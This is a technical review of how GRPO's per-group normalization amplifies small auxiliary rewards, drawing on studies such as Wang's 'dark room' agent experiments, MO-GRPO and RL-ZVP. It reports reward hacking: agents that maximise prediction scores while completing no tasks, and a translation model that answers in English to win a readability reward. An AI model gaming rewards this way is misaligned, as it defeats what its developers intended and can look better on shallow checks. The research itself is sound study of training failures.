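A gate withholds the auxiliary reward from failed attempts, where GRPO's normalization would otherwise enlarge it. Other researchers would instead change the normalization so that a small coefficient has a small effect in every group. Their strongest evidence is Wang's July 2026 study, which kept one auxiliary reward fixed and varied how it reached the model.

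### A reward for predicting the next observation

Wang trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters as agents. Most runs used ALFWorld, a collection of text-based household tasks. The agent has up to 50 steps per task and receives a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. Other runs used WebShop, where the agent searches an online shop for a product, and a synthetic world of rooms and devices with hidden rules.

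At each step the agent also predicted three features of its next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program compared the prediction with what the agent then saw and gave it a score $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The agent earned the change in that score:

$$r_{\text{pred}}(t)=\lambda\,(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}),\qquad \lambda=0.1$$

Over an episode these rewards add up to $\lambda(\Phi_T-\Phi_0)$, which is never more than 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success. The formula resembles the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues, but their guarantee does not apply, because $\Phi$ is computed from the agent's own predictions and so depends on the policy.

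The study comprises 74 training runs, a few of which were unfinished when it appeared. Wang preregistered predictions by publishing their cryptographic fingerprints, and reports the ones that failed. One failed prediction was that the largest model would collapse last, but the 4-billion-parameter model lasted longer.

### Perfect predictions and no success

All eleven runs that kept the prediction reward throughout training under GRPO's usual normalization collapsed. This count excludes runs in the synthetic world, where the model hardly ever succeeded to begin with. On the household tasks, success reached zero at training step 30 in the smallest model, 85 in the middle one and 65 in the largest. By the end of training, the agents predicted every observation correctly but used all 50 steps of each episode without completing any tasks.

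The study takes its name from a puzzle for theories that say the brain tries to minimize surprise. These theories need to explain why animals don't retreat to a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. The trained agents did roughly that. A collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time instead of 21%. It also made fewer invalid actions (0.5% against 17.3%), so a developer who checked only whether actions were valid would have rated it the better agent.

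Wang explains the collapse as a feedback loop. When all attempts at a task fail, most of the differences in their rewards come from the prediction scores, and normalization enlarges those differences to the same scale as in other groups. The update then favours behaviour with predictable results. An agent that stays in familiar places succeeds less often, which produces more all-fail groups and gives the prediction reward more influence. In a run with eight attempts per group, the share of all-fail groups rose from 50–60% to 100% and stayed there, while in healthy runs it fell to about 25%.

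The shopping task shows that the prediction reward can do harm even when the task rewards in a group are not exactly tied. The task reward is a matching score between 0 and 1, so strict all-fail groups do not form. With a small catalogue, success was 60.4% without the prediction reward and 1.0% with it. With the full catalogue of 1.18 million products, the agent trained with the prediction reward kept pace with its baseline for about 60 steps and then collapsed. A filter that removes only exact ties would not have protected either run. The failure depends on whether the auxiliary reward varies more than the task reward among the values that GRPO normalizes together.

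### Tests of the cause

Wang changed one part of the set-up at a time, using the 4-billion-parameter model on the household tasks. The table shows success during training, averaged over the last six checks, and the final model's success in a separate evaluation on 140 games. All results are for the same random seed.

| Prediction reward | Normalization | In training (%) | 140 games (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
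| No | Usual | 49.5 | 42.9 |
| Yes | Usual | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Yes | Mean-only | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| No | Mean-only | 52.6 | 57.9 |
| Yes | Usual, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6 | 40.7 |
| Yes | Each reward normalized separately | 31.2 | 27.9 |

Reducing the coefficient did not help. Runs with coefficients of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 ended at 1.0%, 0.0% and 1.0% success, and their largest advantages were between about ±7 and ±9, with no downward trend. This is expected because the coefficient cancels algebraically. Larger groups did not help either. With 4, 8 and 16 attempts per group, success reached zero at steps 85, 135 and 80.

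Switching to mean-only normalization prevented the collapse by changing a single setting. Filtering out the all-fail groups also prevented it, but removed between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step. Wang prefers mean-only normalization because the filtered run finished about 10 points below the baseline in training. That gap is only 2 points in the 140-game evaluation, well within chance, so the claim that filtering only partially rescues a run is weak. Mean-only normalization scored higher than filtering in both evaluations, but it also scored higher without any prediction reward, so part of its lead does not come from preventing the collapse.

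The prediction reward never measurably helped. Under mean-only normalization, success was slightly lower with it than without it. For this reward, the simplest remedy would have been to leave it out.

Wang also repeated the recipe with other algorithms. GiGPO collapsed. It compares individual steps as well as whole attempts, but still divides by a group's spread. PPO, which uses a critic, did not collapse. Neither did RLOO, which subtracts the average of the other attempts without dividing, or REINFORCE++, which divides by the spread of the whole batch. This suggests the cause is dividing by a group's spread, rather than comparing attempts or rescaling advantages in general.

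Another control replaced the prediction score with random numbers of the same variance. Success fell to 23.4%, but the agent never became stuck at zero. Amplified noise is therefore harmful on its own, but complete collapse seems to require a reward that the agent can control. Such a reward is not sufficient for collapse, because an agent rewarded only for increases in prediction accuracy could also control its reward, and its success fell to 28.1% without collapsing.

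Wang is an independent researcher working alone, and the study uses one family of models, one agent framework and one kind of prediction. Each run had a quarter of the usual training budget, and most of the tests above were run only once. Healthy runs that differed only in their random seed ended up to 17 points apart. The fall from about 45% to zero is far larger than that and recurred in every comparable run. The fixes follow from the same algebra, but their ranking is much less certain.

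### Why pooling steps makes the amplification larger

In an ordinary group of four attempts, no advantage can exceed 1.5 in size, but Wang measured values between 5 and 9. Values this large were possible because the training software pooled every step of every attempt, and larger pools allow larger advantages.

Pooling also makes the cap on the episode total ineffective, because GRPO uses only the rewards of the individual steps. An agent whose predictions alternate between right and wrong earns +0.1 and −0.1 in turn, so its total stays within 0.1 of zero however many steps the episode has.

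The rarer such changes are, the larger their advantages become. Suppose that in an all-fail group a share $p$ of the steps earns +0.1 or −0.1, in equal numbers, and all other steps earn nothing. The mean is zero and the standard deviation is $0.1\sqrt p$, so each of these steps gets an advantage of

$$\pm\frac{0.1}{0.1\sqrt p}=\pm\frac1{\sqrt p}$$

The advantages are ±1.4 if half the steps change the score, and ±7.1, about the size observed, if 2% do. An agent that has nearly mastered prediction is therefore penalized heavily for each remaining surprise, such as entering an unfamiliar room. The real pool also contained the penalty for invalid actions, and Wang did not log how much each term contributed. The runs without a prediction reward had the same penalty and did not collapse, so the penalty alone was not the cause.

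### Warning signs and failed rescues

Falling entropy alone was a poor warning of collapse, because it also occurred in successful runs. One model's entropy dropped to 0.04 just before its success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. Wang's rule therefore raises an alarm only when entropy has fallen, prediction accuracy has reached 0.95, and episodes last at least 95% of the permitted length. After setting the thresholds on four collapsed runs, Wang applied the rule to 14 others. It flagged all three collapses among them, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, and raised one false alarm in the 11 runs that stayed healthy. The result is promising, but the sample is small, two of the healthy runs had helped motivate the rule, and several later collapses were never checked against it.

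Verma noticed a similar sequence in the search agent, where the number of turns per episode became erratic about 15 steps before the reward fell. As a rule of thumb, Verma saves a checkpoint and intervenes when the number of turns exceeds one and a half times its normal level.

Early warning matters because Wang could not revive a collapsed model. Training the smallest model for 120 more steps produced no successes. Gradually lowering the coefficient to zero also failed, because the decline began while it was still at 0.068. Switching a collapsed model to mean-only normalization removed the large advantages, but the model still scored zero on 11 consecutive checks. When every attempt fails and every prediction is right, neither reward differs between attempts, so neither gives a signal for improvement.

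The KL penalty was still active in these runs, with a coefficient of 0.01. After the collapse, entropy rose again and the models ranked in the same order by entropy as they had at the start, as one would expect if the penalty was pulling them back, but success did not recover. The only schedule that worked removed the prediction reward before the decline began, and that run finished at 40.1%.

### The same signal in the loss

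Wang then moved the prediction task out of the reward. Alongside GRPO on the task reward, the model received ordinary supervised training, with a weight of 0.1, on the correct description of the next observation. This appeared to work very well at 4 billion parameters. Over three seeds, success on 140 games was 68.6%, 57.9% and 52.1%, compared with 42.9%, 40.7% and 48.6% without the supervised training.

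The improvement did not come from the content of the predictions. When Wang shuffled the correct descriptions so that they no longer matched the situation, the first two seeds reached 81.4% and 67.9%. Descriptions filled with unrelated words gave 87.1%, and bare random words gave 67.9%, in one evaluated run each. More updates on the same data without extra targets gave 48.6%. Wang concludes that the additional supervised updates act as a regularizer, though the study does not establish how. The benefit was unreliable on the shopping task, where one seed finished 3 points above the baseline and the other 14 points below.

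With the same recipe at 8 billion parameters, two of the three seeds that used real descriptions at full weight ended at zero success, one of them after reaching 71.9%. The third reached 85.0%, compared with 45.0% for the baseline. A run with shuffled descriptions reached 79.3%, and a run with real descriptions at half weight also did not collapse. Wang suspects that the real signal at full weight caused the collapses, but if every run with an added loss had a two-in-three chance of collapsing, the shuffled and half-weight runs would still both survive one time in nine.

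The 8-billion-parameter collapses also limit the case against normalization, because no auxiliary reward passed through the advantage in these runs. In the collapsed run with detailed logs, every attempt in every group failed, so the task gradient was zero while the supervised loss kept updating the model. Mean-only normalization does not affect an auxiliary term in the loss.

### Mean-only normalization beyond one study

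The best-known mean-only method is Dr. GRPO, which also changes how GRPO averages over the tokens of an answer. Bay and Yearick point out that without division by the spread, the update follows the gradient of plain average accuracy. Subtracting the group mean is equivalent to using RLOO's baseline, apart from a constant factor. The division by the spread, not the choice of baseline, therefore changes what training optimizes.

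Removing the division also changes how much a first success counts. In their formula, a group with one correct answer out of eight has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO, but only 44% under mean-only normalization. If a developer removes the division to restrain auxiliary rewards, the model also learns more slowly from rare successes.

*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) reports that removing the division also prevented collapse with a different shaped reward from Wang's. In its example of an all-fail group, rewards range from about −0.30 to −0.05, and the division turns them into advantages of about ±1.4. In the runs that collapsed under the usual normalization, final answers had shrunk to 1–18 tokens. Without the division, they were 151–202 tokens in one setting and 288–333 in another. Each mean-only result comes from a single run, and the paper does not claim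 that Dr. GRPO is immune to collapse in general.

Dividing by the group's spread can do harm even without an auxiliary term. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained models to forecast events, using scoring rules under which the best strategy is to report one's true probability. The division made the probabilities too extreme and worsened both scores tested. The accuracy of the top forecast did not change significantly, so a developer who monitors only accuracy would miss the problem.

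### Normalizing each reward separately

Other researchers keep the division but apply it to each reward before adding them up. They were trying to stop rewards with a large spread from drowning out the others, which is a different problem.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculated how strongly GRPO's advantage correlates with each of several rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated with one another, the correlation for reward $k$ is its standard deviation divided by that of the total:

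$$\operatorname{Corr}(R_k,A)=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_K^2}}$$

If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the summed reward are 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second. MO-GRPO subtracts each reward's mean and divides by its standard deviation before adding the results. Each of $K$ uncorrelated rewards then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$ with the sum, which is 0.71 for two rewards.

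Mean-only normalization does not solve this problem, because dividing all the advantages by a common number does not change their correlations. In a translation experiment, a Llama model received separate rewards for accuracy and readable Japanese. With GRPO, it learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually to answer in English, which got a high readability score.

| Training (English to Japanese) | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred to untrained model (%) |
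|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0 |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6 |
| Mean-only | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8 |

The last column gives the verdict of a judge model not used in training. In translation into Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs and 70.7% of the mean-only model's were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. Fixing the reward by heavily penalizing non-Chinese outputs worked almost as well. With that penalty, all three methods nearly always produced Chinese, and the judge's preference was 71.5% for GRPO and 74.0% for MO-GRPO.

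Ichihara and colleagues also tried dividing each reward by a fixed spread measured before training. This also prevented the exploitation, with only slightly lower performance, which suggests that the rewards need comparable scales but not necessarily a new scale for every group. The fixed version requires representative data, but it would not enlarge a tiny difference when that is the only difference in a group.

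NVIDIA's *GDPO* is another method of this kind. It addresses the information GRPO loses by normalizing the total reward. Suppose two answers can each earn up to two points, one for each of two rewards. If one answer earns nothing, GRPO gives the other an advantage of +0.71 whether it earned one point or both. GDPO normalizes each reward separately, so the advantage is +0.71 for one point and +1.41 for both. It then rescales the advantages over the whole batch.

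In the tool-calling experiment, GDPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over five runs from 30.2% under GRPO to 32.8%, and its average rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. Mean-only normalization produced no correctly formatted outputs, so the amplification that ruined Wang's agents may have been useful here.

The *GDPO* experiments on mathematics combined a reward for correct answers with one for staying under 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition for a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 55.4% before this training.

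| Length reward | GRPO (%) | GDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| For all short answers | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| For short, correct answers only | 53.3 | 57.7 |

Separate normalization and the gate each add about 3 points, and together they add 7.5. Only the combination beats the starting model, although every version greatly shortens the answers. These runs also used dynamic sampling, so they may be weak evidence of what separate normalization does in groups without a task signal.

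Some support comes from outside NVIDIA. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2% higher accuracy on average with GDPO than with GRPO for models trained with several rewards to answer questions about images.

### Why a tiny difference still gets unit scale

With a task reward $r$, an auxiliary score $f$ and a weight $w$ applied after normalization, separate normalization gives

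$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}+w\,\frac{f_i-\bar f}{s_f}$$

where $s_r$ and $s_f$ are the spreads within the group. Any coefficient inside $f$ cancels, now in mixed groups as well as in all-fail ones. The weight $w$ survives this step, which is an improvement over GRPO. At $w=0.1$, the one badly formatted answer in a group of eight loses 0.28 compared with an otherwise identical answer, whether the group is mixed or entirely wrong. Under GRPO with a format reward of 0.1, it lost 0.18 in the mixed group and 2.83 in the wrong one.

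The size of the difference still has no effect. If seven wrong answers have 1,000 tokens and the eighth has 1,001, a length penalty gives the eighth a normalized score of −2.47, the same score it would get with 10,000 tokens. MO-GRPO gives every reward a weight of 1, so this score enters the update at full size. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are unsuitable when one goal matters more than another, and leave other weights to future work.

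GDPO's final rescaling can partly or fully undo the weight on the auxiliary term. Suppose the auxiliary score varies in every group, is uncorrelated with the task reward, and has a weight of 0.1. If the task reward varies in only a fifth of the groups, the standard deviation over the batch is about $\sqrt{0.2+0.1^2}=0.46$, and dividing by it raises the auxiliary term's effective weight from 0.1 to 0.22. If the task reward varies in no group, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the weight cancels.

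Wang's run with separate normalization fits this analysis. It limited the prediction term's contribution to 0.1, and the measured contributions were 0.07 to 0.08. Contributions in the mean-only run were slightly larger, at about 0.1, but that run still did much better. Wang explains that the pressure fades under mean-only normalization when attempts stop differing, while separate normalization keeps restoring it. A second seed with separate normalization also finished below its baseline, scoring 32.1% against 40.7% on 140 games. The two seeds make it likely that separate normalization is harmful, but they do not confirm Wang's explanation.

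### Verma's four failed attempts

Verma independently developed a similar method, also called GDPO, for the Wikipedia search agent. The method normalized the agent's five reward terms separately. None of the four versions matched the earlier gated reward, which combined everything into one number before normalization.

| Version | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Five separate rewards | Failed |
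| G2 | Rewards for search strategy | Unstable, crashed |
| G3 | Strategy rewards with a gate | Ran out of memory near step 213, no learning |
| G4 | Rewards for useful searches within a budget | No learning by about step 250 |

Verma blames correlations between the rewards. An agent that searches thoroughly tends to ground its answers well but also to incur higher costs, so the normalized terms oppose each other. This explanation works for rewards that move in opposite directions, but correctness and grounding tend to rise together, so they should reinforce each other.

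Dilution is a simpler explanation, and Verma also mentions it. By the formula in MO-GRPO, if five equally weighted rewards were uncorrelated, correctness would have a correlation of only $1/\sqrt5$, or about 0.45, with the total. On questions where every answer is wrong, correctness would have no influence, while the other four terms would remain at full strength. The runs are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. They changed several things at once, two have no recorded best score, and at least one ended for technical reasons.

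### The defence of the division

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* gives the main argument for keeping the division by the standard deviation. An optimizer can safely take longer steps where the curvature is lower, meaning that the gradient changes more slowly. For a simplified model with right-or-wrong rewards, the paper proves that, near the current parameters, the curvature of the expected reward on a prompt is at most a constant times the standard deviation $\sigma$ of that reward. A common rule sets the step size to one over the curvature, and dividing by $\sigma$ does this separately for each prompt.

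In this analysis, GRPO has a better guaranteed convergence rate than the version without division if $\sigma$, which can be at most 0.5, averages below 0.4 over prompts and training steps. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average was about 0.19, well below this threshold. The proof assumes exact gradients and no interference between prompts, but in practice the gradients of different prompts became increasingly aligned during training.

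The experiments suggest that the usual normalization has a moderate benefit. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics problems, all methods performed alike for the first 100 steps. By step 300, the usual normalization scored higher than mean-only normalization, by about 3 points on the easy problems and 7 on the hard ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model that had already solved most of its training problems, the methods were statistically indistinguishable. The paper's explanation is that the few remaining problems had similar spreads, so separate step sizes made no difference.

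None of these experiments includes an auxiliary reward, and in the theory $\sigma$ is the spread of the task reward. When every attempt in a group fails and there is an auxiliary reward, $\sigma$ measures only the spread of that reward. The curvature of that reward's expected value is proportional to the reward's coefficient, so by the same reasoning dividing by $\sigma$ permits a full-sized step towards the auxiliary goal. That step size is appropriate for the auxiliary objective, but the developer meant that objective to count for very little. Wang accepts the defence where the variation within a group reflects how well the attempts did the task, and rejects it where an auxiliary term supplies most of it.

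Dividing by a value that does not depend on the auxiliary reward in a single group could keep some of the benefit. In the harder of the two 7-billion-parameter experiments, dividing by the spread of the whole batch gave results between those of the usual and the mean-only normalization. Wang's REINFORCE++ run also used batch-wide division, and training did not fail with the prediction reward. The run finished at 48.4%, against 55.2% for its own baseline, a gap within the noise of single runs.

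Another option is to compute the divisor from the task reward alone and skip the division when all the task rewards are equal. In a group of eight right-or-wrong answers, any divisor used would be at least 0.33, so dividing by it could enlarge an auxiliary difference about threefold at most. None of these studies tested this option.

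## Whether groups of failed answers hold anything worth learning

Researchers who filter out groups in which every attempt failed assume that the model can learn nothing from them. The filter in *RAGEN-2* even drops groups whose failures differ slightly in score. Other researchers try to learn from all-fail groups. Some use the model's uncertainty about each token as a signal, and some use only the fact that the attempts failed. Others add outside information, such as a better prompt or a stronger model's solution. These approaches carry different risks, because only outside information can show the model an answer it would not have found by itself.

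### Weighting tokens by the model's uncertainty

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, argue that training should reward correct answers and penalize wrong ones even when a group contains no contrast. Their method, RL-ZVP, leaves mixed groups to ordinary GRPO. On a zero-variance prompt, it replaces the zero advantage with one computed from $H_{i,t}$, the entropy of the model's choice at position $t$ of answer $i$:

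$$A_{i,t}=\begin{cases}\alpha\,H_{i,t} & \text{if every answer is right}\\[2pt] -\alpha\,\big(\max_k H_{i,k}-H_{i,t}\big) & \text{if every answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the most uncertain token in an answer has an entropy of 4. In an all-fail group, a token with zero entropy gets an advantage of −0.4, one with an entropy of 3 gets −0.1, and the most uncertain token gets 0. In an all-pass group, the same tokens get 0, +0.3 and +0.4. Uncertain tokens tend to be the points where reasoning branches. RL-ZVP reinforces those choices after a success and penalizes them little or not at all after a failure, so the model can still make them later.

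These advantages are not divided by the group's spread, so $\alpha$ keeps its intended effect. Early in training, the most uncertain fifth of tokens often had entropies between 2 and 10. At $\alpha=0.1$, those entropies give advantages of up to 1, as large as those in an evenly split group.

### Whether entropy becomes the objective

RL-ZVP treats the entropy as a fixed number, so no gradient flows through it as it would with an entropy bonus. Entropy can still become the objective through the advantage. Consider a problem that the model never solves, so that every group is all-fail. Write $M$ for the highest entropy in an answer and $s_t$ for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$. Leaving out clipping and the averaging over length, the expected update from one answer is

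$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[M\sum_t s_t\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t H_t\,s_t\Big]$$

The second term is zero because the text before position $t$ determines $H_t$, and a weight that does not depend on the sampled token has no average effect, just as a baseline has none. The first term is the policy gradient for a reward of $-\alpha M$. On a problem it never solves, the model therefore learns, on average, to write answers whose most uncertain position is less uncertain. This objective has the opposite sign to an entropy bonus and is unrelated to correctness.

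Le and colleagues do not make this calculation, but their larger run is consistent with it. Entropy fell sharply at the start, when the model solved only about 2% of problems, and levelled off after roughly 300 updates. Reinforcing successes also lowers entropy, so the drop does not prove the calculation correct.

Their ablations suggest that all-fail groups contribute little by themselves. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

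| Treatment of zero-variance groups | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Zero advantage (GRPO) | 46.8 |
| Entropy weights on all-fail groups only | 47.3 |
| Entropy weights on all-pass groups only | 47.8 |
| Entropy weights on both (RL-ZVP) | 49.9 |
| Advantages of +1 and −1 on both | 46.9 |
| RL-ZVP, but with a penalty of $\alpha H$ on failures | 46.6 |

Training on all-fail groups added 0.5 points to GRPO, and 2.1 points when the model was already learning from all-pass groups. More than two thirds of the full method's lead over GRPO comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems. The method is also sensitive to its coefficient $\alpha$, doing no better than GRPO at 0.05 and worse at 0.3.

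### RL-ZVP against filtering

Le and colleagues compared RL-ZVP with DAPO's dynamic sampling and with GRESO, which uses prompts' histories to predict which will have zero variance and skips those before sampling. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on the MATH dataset and an 8-billion-parameter model on DAPO's harder problems, and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Method | 1.7B accuracy (%) | Rollouts | 8B accuracy (%) | Rollouts | Updates (8B) |
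|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.1 | 172,000 | 49.9 | 541,000 | 1,056 |
| Dynamic sampling, short run | 30.6 | 172,000 | 35.1 | 827,000 | 32 |
| Dynamic sampling, long run | 32.9 | 422,000 | 49.6 | 2,859,000 | 1,056 |
| GRESO, long run | 32.4 | 272,000 | 49.0 | 2,159,000 | 1,056 |
| RL-ZVP | 33.9 | 172,000 | 55.1 | 541,000 | 1,056 |

RL-ZVP's 20-point lead over the short filtered run with the 8-billion-parameter model means little, because the filtered model received only 32 updates. The filter had to collect 512 informative prompts before each round of updates, and hardly any prompts were informative at that time. A smaller batch would have allowed more updates from the same rollouts.

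The long runs are a better test. In them, RL-ZVP beat dynamic sampling by 1.0 and 5.5 points with far fewer rollouts. However, dynamic sampling did no better than plain GRPO on the larger model, despite using five times as many rollouts and filling its batches with informative prompts. It added 8 points in ByteDance's own experiments, so this result is surprising and suggests that the dynamic sampling baseline was poorly tuned.

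Results on other models are less favourable. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, RL-ZVP averaged 24.2%, compared with 24.0% for the long filtered run. In *Distill Where You Fail*, Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran RL-ZVP on three instruction-tuned Qwen models. In mathematics, it scored 2.1, 2.4 and 0.2 points below GRPO. In code, it matched GRPO on one model and beat it by 4.0 and 5.6 points on the others. Instruction-tuned models may have lower entropy, so a coefficient that suits a base model may not suit them.

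A different internal signal may work better than entropy. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained models only on rollouts from zero-variance groups, using a method called CPO that weights tokens by a measure of disagreement meant to track their correctness. CPO scored 3.2 points higher than RL-ZVP on average. Yu and colleagues use the model's divergence from its reference. In an all-fail group, their method penalizes tokens most where the model has become more certain than the reference, which closely resembles a KL penalty.

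### Penalizing failure as such

The simplest way to use a failed group is to make every answer in it less likely. Engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute tested this in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on training DeepSeek-V4-Flash to turn business problems into programs for an optimization solver. When a group has no correct answer, their Virtual Reward method replaces the usual baseline, the group's mean, with 0.1. A program that runs but gives the wrong result scores 0, one with no usable model or code scores −0.1, and one with a basic coding error scores −0.15. Subtracting the baseline gives advantages of −0.1, −0.2 and −0.25, so the update discourages every failure, and discourages the lower-scoring ones more.

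For right-or-wrong rewards and a fixed baseline $c$, the SLAI team calculated the average gradient that this adds on a problem with success probability $p$:

$$c\,G\,(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla_\theta p\;=\;c\,\nabla_\theta\big[1-(1-p)^G\big]$$

The bracket is the probability of at least one success in $G$ attempts, so the penalty encourages the model to find a first success, but the effect is modest. The average gradient of ordinary mean-only GRPO, summed over a group, is $(G-1)\nabla_\theta p$. With eight attempts and $c=0.1$, that coefficient is 7, and the penalty adds at most 0.8, or 11%, in the same direction.

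Both gradients contain $\nabla_\theta p$, which equals $p\,\nabla_\theta\log p$ and is usually tiny when $p$ is tiny. Failed answers are therefore informative mainly on problems the model sometimes solves. On a problem far beyond its ability, the penalties average to nearly zero, and each update mostly reflects which wrong answers the model happened to sample.

He and colleagues added virtual reward samples to uniform groups, which reduced the share of groups without a gradient by 58 to 63%. The reduction is not evidence that the model learned anything useful, because the added samples themselves create the missing variance.

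### Where the removed probability goes

Making one token less likely makes the others more likely, and the most probable alternative gains most. Suppose a model chooses among three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a failed answer used the first. After one gradient step of size 1 on the logits to penalize that token, the probabilities are about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. The second token receives 87% of the probability removed from the first, whether or not it leads to a better answer. If the failed answer had used the rarest token, most of the probability it lost would have gone to the most likely token. Penalizing failed answers can therefore raise or lower entropy, depending on which tokens they contain.

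A penalty on a whole answer also discourages its good parts. Yu and colleagues had a separate language model judge each reasoning step in answers to 500 MATH problems without seeing whether the final answer was right. The model marked 51.5% of the steps in the wrong answers as correct.

The SLAI team compared the Virtual Reward with two alternatives over 200 updates. Downsampling cuts attempts from eight to two on prompts that the model solved on every attempt the last time they came up, and gives the saved attempts to other prompts. Replay replaces one failed answer in each all-wrong group with a stored correct answer to the same problem. The table shows accuracy on 177 validation problems, each in two versions, and the state of the model in the last ten updates.

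| Method | At the start (%) | Best (%) | At the end (%) | Entropy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean as baseline | 40.1 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 0.044 | 2,729 |
| Downsampling | 34.5 | 49.2 | 48.9 | 0.057 | 2,129 |
| Replay | 37.3 | 49.7 | 42.7 | 0.058 | 3,118 |
| Virtual Reward | 33.9 | 47.2 | 44.4 | 0.132 | 6,247 |

All four runs started from the same model, but numerical differences in the distributed system made their starting scores differ by up to 6 points. Their best scores differ by less than that, so the table does not establish a ranking.

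Entropy and length rise much more under the Virtual Reward. Training rewards were higher than the baseline's between updates 41 and 100, but entropy later reached three times the baseline's and answers became more than twice as long. The SLAI team blames the constant penalty, which kept pushing probability away from failures without a positive target. Averaging the loss over each answer's tokens made this worse, since a failed answer of 6,000 tokens gets half the penalty per token of one with 3,000. Lowering $c$ during training might have kept the early gain in reward, but the team did not test this.

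Replay had the clearest effect on hard training problems. In the last quarter of training, the model succeeded in 37.8% of its own attempts at a selected set of these problems, compared with 4.4% for the baseline. Validation accuracy did not improve, so the model may largely have memorized the stored answers.

### Grading failures with outside information

The SLAI team kept the group mean in its final recipe and relied on the graded scores for failures. These scores contain outside information because the solver reports whether a program ran. On the institute's 93 hardest test problems, grading failures raised average accuracy from 25.5% to 34.4%. Excluding attempts that hit a time or size limit raised it further, to 35.9%.

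With grading, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose by only 2.2 points, or two problems. The model mainly became more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time, as one would expect from a reward for working code. The recipe uses mean-only normalization, so the differences of 0.1 and 0.15 stayed small next to the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Mosaic's penalty for web agents that give up early also ranks failures, but by effort rather than how close they came to a working solution.

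### Rewriting the prompt until an attempt succeeds

Another approach is to look for a successful answer so that the task reward can supply the training signal. *P2O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding instructions to hard problems, defined as those solved in at most one of six attempts. After each pass through the data, a language model reads failed answers and the checker's feedback, then proposes better instructions. A search algorithm called GEPA keeps a varied set of the instructions that work.

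In the next pass, the model answers hard problems with the instructions $z$ added, but the update uses the original question $x$:

$$A(x,\tilde y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x),\qquad \tilde y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z)$$

The model therefore learns to produce the successful answer without the instructions. Computing the update with the instructions in place lowered average accuracy from 65.2% to 55.6%, because the model came to depend on them. P2O also ignores tokens whose probability changes too much when the instructions are removed. In one comparison, training without this safeguard collapsed late in the run.

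Curiosity rewards are also meant to produce a first success, but they reinforce novelty along the way. P2O rewards only correct answers, so it adds no auxiliary reward that could dominate training. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B after training on two sets of 5,000 problems.

| Method | DeepMath (%) | DeepScaler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 6 attempts | 54.8 | 60.5 |
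| GRPO, 8 attempts | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, 12 attempts | 54.7 | 57.0 |
| DAPO with dynamic sampling | 51.6 | 58.8 |
| P2O, instructions from the model itself | 63.0 | 64.7 |
| P2O, instructions from a stronger model | 58.5 | 64.0 |

P2O is best compared with GRPO using eight attempts, because P2O's search for instructions uses about two extra attempts per problem. P2O scored about 8 points higher on both sets. On DeepScaler, GRPO scored 4 points higher with six attempts than with eight, so single runs can evidently differ by several points. P2O still scored higher than every version of GRPO.

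The number of problems the model could not solve also fell steadily during training. The benefit probably comes from having the checker test many different approaches to a problem. It does not seem to come from a teacher's knowledge, because instructions written by the untrained model worked better than those from the stronger one. However, the hard set includes problems with one success in six attempts, so part of the gain may come from groups that already had a task signal.

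Raising the sampling temperature is a simpler way to look for a correct answer. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) sets each prompt's temperature based on its history and reports better average and majority-vote accuracy. Like a modest entropy bonus, a higher temperature should help most on problems the model can nearly solve.

### Learning from a teacher on failed prompts

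On-policy distillation gives a student model feedback from a stronger teacher on every token of a failed answer. Each token's advantage is

$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

which is negative wherever the teacher finds the token less likely than the student does. Han and colleagues found that this works best on problems that the student fails and the teacher reliably solves. In a collection of 57,000 problems, a small Qwen3 model failed all eight attempts at about 9,000, and its teacher solved about 2,000 of those every time. Distillation on these 2,000 gave better results than distillation on the whole collection.

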